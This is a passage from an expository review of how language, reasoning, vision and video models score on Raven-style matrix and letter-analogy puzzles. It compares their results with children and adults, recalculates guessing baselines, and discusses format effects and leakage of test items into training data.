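| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Three of the four models outscored the children on the Latin alphabet, but all four scored much lower than the children on the symbols. The children's scores did not fall. Both groups worked through the alphabets in the same order, with the same rules, so practice may have helped the children on the later ones, but the models were also given the earlier problems and their own answers.

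Stevenson and colleagues then tested each rule separately. The models could repeat a symbol in any alphabet, but they had trouble finding the symbol before a given one, or two places after it, which fits the counting explanation. However, Claude 3.5 could name neighbouring symbols about equally well in all three alphabets when asked directly, and still did worse on the symbol analogies, so counting can't fully explain the results for at least that model.

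The models could write at most ten tokens per answer, so they had no room to write out their reasoning. The experiment shows that these 2024 models couldn't apply the rules to a new alphabet in one step, as eight-year-olds apparently could. It doesn't show what they could have done with more steps, which reasoning models use.

### Longer rows and larger numbers

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. *I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, with two ordinary language models, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. The puzzles used I-RAVEN's centre layout, which has one object per picture, and were written as numbers.

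Arithmetic rules are much harder in the longer rows of I-RAVEN-X, which the ARLC team had used to test its system. The solver adds or subtracts two numbers in a three-column puzzle but has to combine nine in a ten-column puzzle. The table gives the share of whole puzzles solved and the share of attributes under an arithmetic rule that the model got right.

| Model | I-RAVEN: puzzles | I-RAVEN: arithmetic | I-RAVEN-X: puzzles | I-RAVEN-X: arithmetic |
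|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 85.0% | 45.0% | 74.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 93.2% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 8.4% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 92.6% | 86.1% | 80.6% | 60.1% |
| R1 | 80.6% | 74.8% | 82.8% | 65.8% |

The language models almost entirely lost the arithmetic rule and still solved three-quarters of the puzzles. This is less odd than it looks. Each picture has three attributes. Shape never follows an arithmetic rule, and the other two each do so a quarter of the time. So 9/16 of the puzzles contain no arithmetic, 6/16 have it on one attribute and 1/16 on two. The eight options are all the combinations of two values for each attribute, so a solver who knows every rule except arithmetic is left with one, two or four options. On average it scores:

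9/16 × 1 + 6/16 × 1/2 + 1/16 × 1/4 = 76.6%

GPT-4 scored exactly that, and Llama 3 came close. Their puzzle scores are consistent with models that could copy and continue values over ten columns but could not add.

The reasoning models' lead in arithmetic is probably exaggerated. Camposampiero and colleagues report an average of 63.0% for them and 4.4% for the language models. But the reasoning models picked from eight options, so guessing would give them the right value of an attribute half the time. The language models seem to have written out the missing values without options, because guessing between two values would be very unlikely to produce a score as low as 0.4%. On whole puzzles, where guessing can help both kinds of model, R1 leads GPT-4 by six points.

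R1 achieved this lead with less help, though. The team asked GPT-4 about each attribute separately, seven times each, and took the majority answer, for a total of 21 prompts per puzzle. R1 answered each puzzle once, writing about 5,500 tokens per puzzle, while o3-mini at high effort wrote about 19,000.

### Uncertain values

Writing a puzzle as exact numbers assumes that someone has already read the picture without mistakes. To loosen this assumption, Camposampiero and colleagues added two kinds of noise to I-RAVEN-X. The first was up to ten extra attributes with random values, like a patterned background unrelated to the rules. The second replaced each value with three neighbouring values and their probabilities, so that 917 might become 916 with 21% probability, 917 with 53% and 918 with 26%.

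| Version of I-RAVEN-X | o3-mini, medium effort | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 81.0% | 82.8% |
| Ten irrelevant attributes | 69.8% | 77.0% |
| Uncertain values | 75.6% | 63.0% |
| Both | 17.0% | 23.2% |

Both models did fairly well with either kind of noise alone but fell nearly to chance (12.5%) when the two were combined. The team concludes that reasoning models can't consider several possible outcomes at once. However, the true value always has a probability above 50%, so a solver can recover the exact puzzle by keeping only the most likely value, without reasoning about probabilities. The models evidently didn't do this reliably when the puzzle also contained many irrelevant numbers.

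The length of the puzzles may be part of the reason. With 13 attributes in each of 29 pictures and three values for each attribute, a puzzle can contain more than 2,000 numbers before the answer options. The team allowed 25,000 tokens of reasoning and o3-mini used more than 18,000 on average, so the model may have run out of tokens on some puzzles. If the team's program couldn't find an answer in the output, it recorded the first option.

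### Pictures and text

Models that accept images can be given the puzzles in their original form. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) included matrix puzzles in NeuroCognition, a set of three tests adapted from human psychology. The picture version used 140 puzzles from RAVEN, 20 for each layout, with each puzzle's grid and answer options combined in a single image. The text version used 200 new matrices whose cells contain strings of characters. For example, the number of capital letters might rise along each row, or every string might start with a digit.

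The study tested ten models, all from 2025. The picture scores here are averages over the seven layouts.

| | Pictures, eight options | Text, eight options | Text, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.4% | 43.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.9% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.1% | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 10.0% | 69.0% | 55.5% |

(The score for people on pictures is the one from the students in the original RAVEN study. Haznitrama and colleagues give it as 81.4%, which looks like a copying error.)

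On puzzles shown as pictures, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-VL-235B scored highest, with 49.3%, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 40.0%. Networks trained on RAVEN had passed 90% in 2019, partly by exploiting its flawed answer options, and the general models could have used the same shortcut by counting which values were most common among the options. Given their low scores, the models seem to have had trouble reading the pictures, though they may not have tried to count.

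Their written reasoning supports the first explanation. Haznitrama and colleagues found that models described features that weren't in the picture and proposed elaborate theories about symmetry where a simple local rule applied. The results were also erratic. GPT-5 solved one of the 20 left-right puzzles and eight of the 20 up-down ones, although the two layouts differ only in how the same two parts are arranged.

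The text version was much harder than pictures for people but easier for the models. The team takes this as evidence that the gap between models and people comes mainly from the format. That is plausible, but the two versions don't contain the same puzzles. Counting vowels and checking alphabetical order are different tasks from comparing shapes, and they suit a program trained on text. A better test would write the RAVEN puzzles out as text and compare results on the same items. The human figure for text also comes from only nine people, who did 15 puzzles in each answer format.

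Switching reasoning off in four models that allowed it improved their multiple-choice text scores and had mixed effects elsewhere. Hints listing the possible kinds of pattern made no significant difference to scores on any version. Labels naming the rules had helped WReN on PGM, but those labels changed the network's weights during training.

Developers have since released newer versions of these models, so the scores describe 2025 models. Some newer models matched picture patterns without error in the study of made-up names, but they had only two options and one simple pattern to deal with, so we can't infer from that result how they would do on a RAVEN puzzle with several rules.

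### Drawing the answer

Deng (2025), in *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation*, tested video generators on puzzles. The model receives an image of the unsolved matrix and a prompt explaining the task, and makes an eight-second video that should end with the missing cell filled in. Human raters and GPT-4o independently scored the result against the correct picture on a five-point scale, and a four or five counted as a success.

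OpenAI's Sora 2 solved 11 of 15 matrix puzzles (73%). The average over six models was 42.2%, and Luma's Ray 2 solved none. Sora 2 did well when shapes or numbers followed a progression, and worse with rotations and combinations of rules. Because each model tried only 15 puzzles, Sora 2's true success rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 92%.

These were also simple puzzles that Deng made, with patterns such as a sequence of colours, so the result can't be compared with a RAVEN score. The format is still notable because a video model has to read the picture and draw the answer, with no options to choose from. Hoshen and Werman's network did something similar with rows of shapes in 2017, after training on exactly that task.

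### Similar puzzles in the training data

The held-out tests on PGM and A-I-RAVEN depended on control of the training set, which nobody has with a model already trained on much of the web. Camposampiero and colleagues point out that the RAVEN and I-RAVEN test puzzles are online with their solutions. A good score on either could come partly from memorisation.

Webb and colleagues created the Digit Matrices themselves, so, as they point out, GPT-3 can't have memorised the answers. But the web is full of number sequences, tables with a constant column, and explanations of how to solve Raven's test, so GPT-3's training data probably included most of the rules in some form. Testing familiar rules in a new format is therefore closer to PGM's held-out pairs test than to its held-out attribute tests.

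Altered puzzles are the best available substitute for held-out test puzzles. A solver that has learned the rule should still succeed when the blank moves or the row grows to ten columns, so a drop in accuracy suggests that it relies on something narrower. The drop isn't proof, because the change can also add a difficulty such as counting or long addition. The reply with code execution is persuasive because it removed the suspected extra difficulty and checked whether the score recovered. An equivalent experiment on pictures would give a model the correct description of each RAVEN panel and count how many of its errors disappeared.

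Text puzzles remove the need for perception. Webb and colleagues say that their digit puzzles gave GPT-3 inputs already divided into objects and attributes, whereas someone solving Raven's test has to identify these from the drawing. Poor perception was a suspected cause of failure in many networks trained on PGM, so GPT-3's success can't be compared directly with their results.

The objection to a million training puzzles was about the amount of experience, and it also applies to GPT-3. GPT-3's 400 billion tokens are roughly 300 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need nearly 7,000 years to finish them, a thousand times as long as our imaginary person needed for PGM. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that such models can't be considered models of how people acquire analogical reasoning. They call the models' ability "fundamentally parasitic on natural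 human intelligence" because it comes from predicting text that people wrote. Their comparison covers only language, though, and a child also spends years looking at and handling things, which GPT-3 never did.
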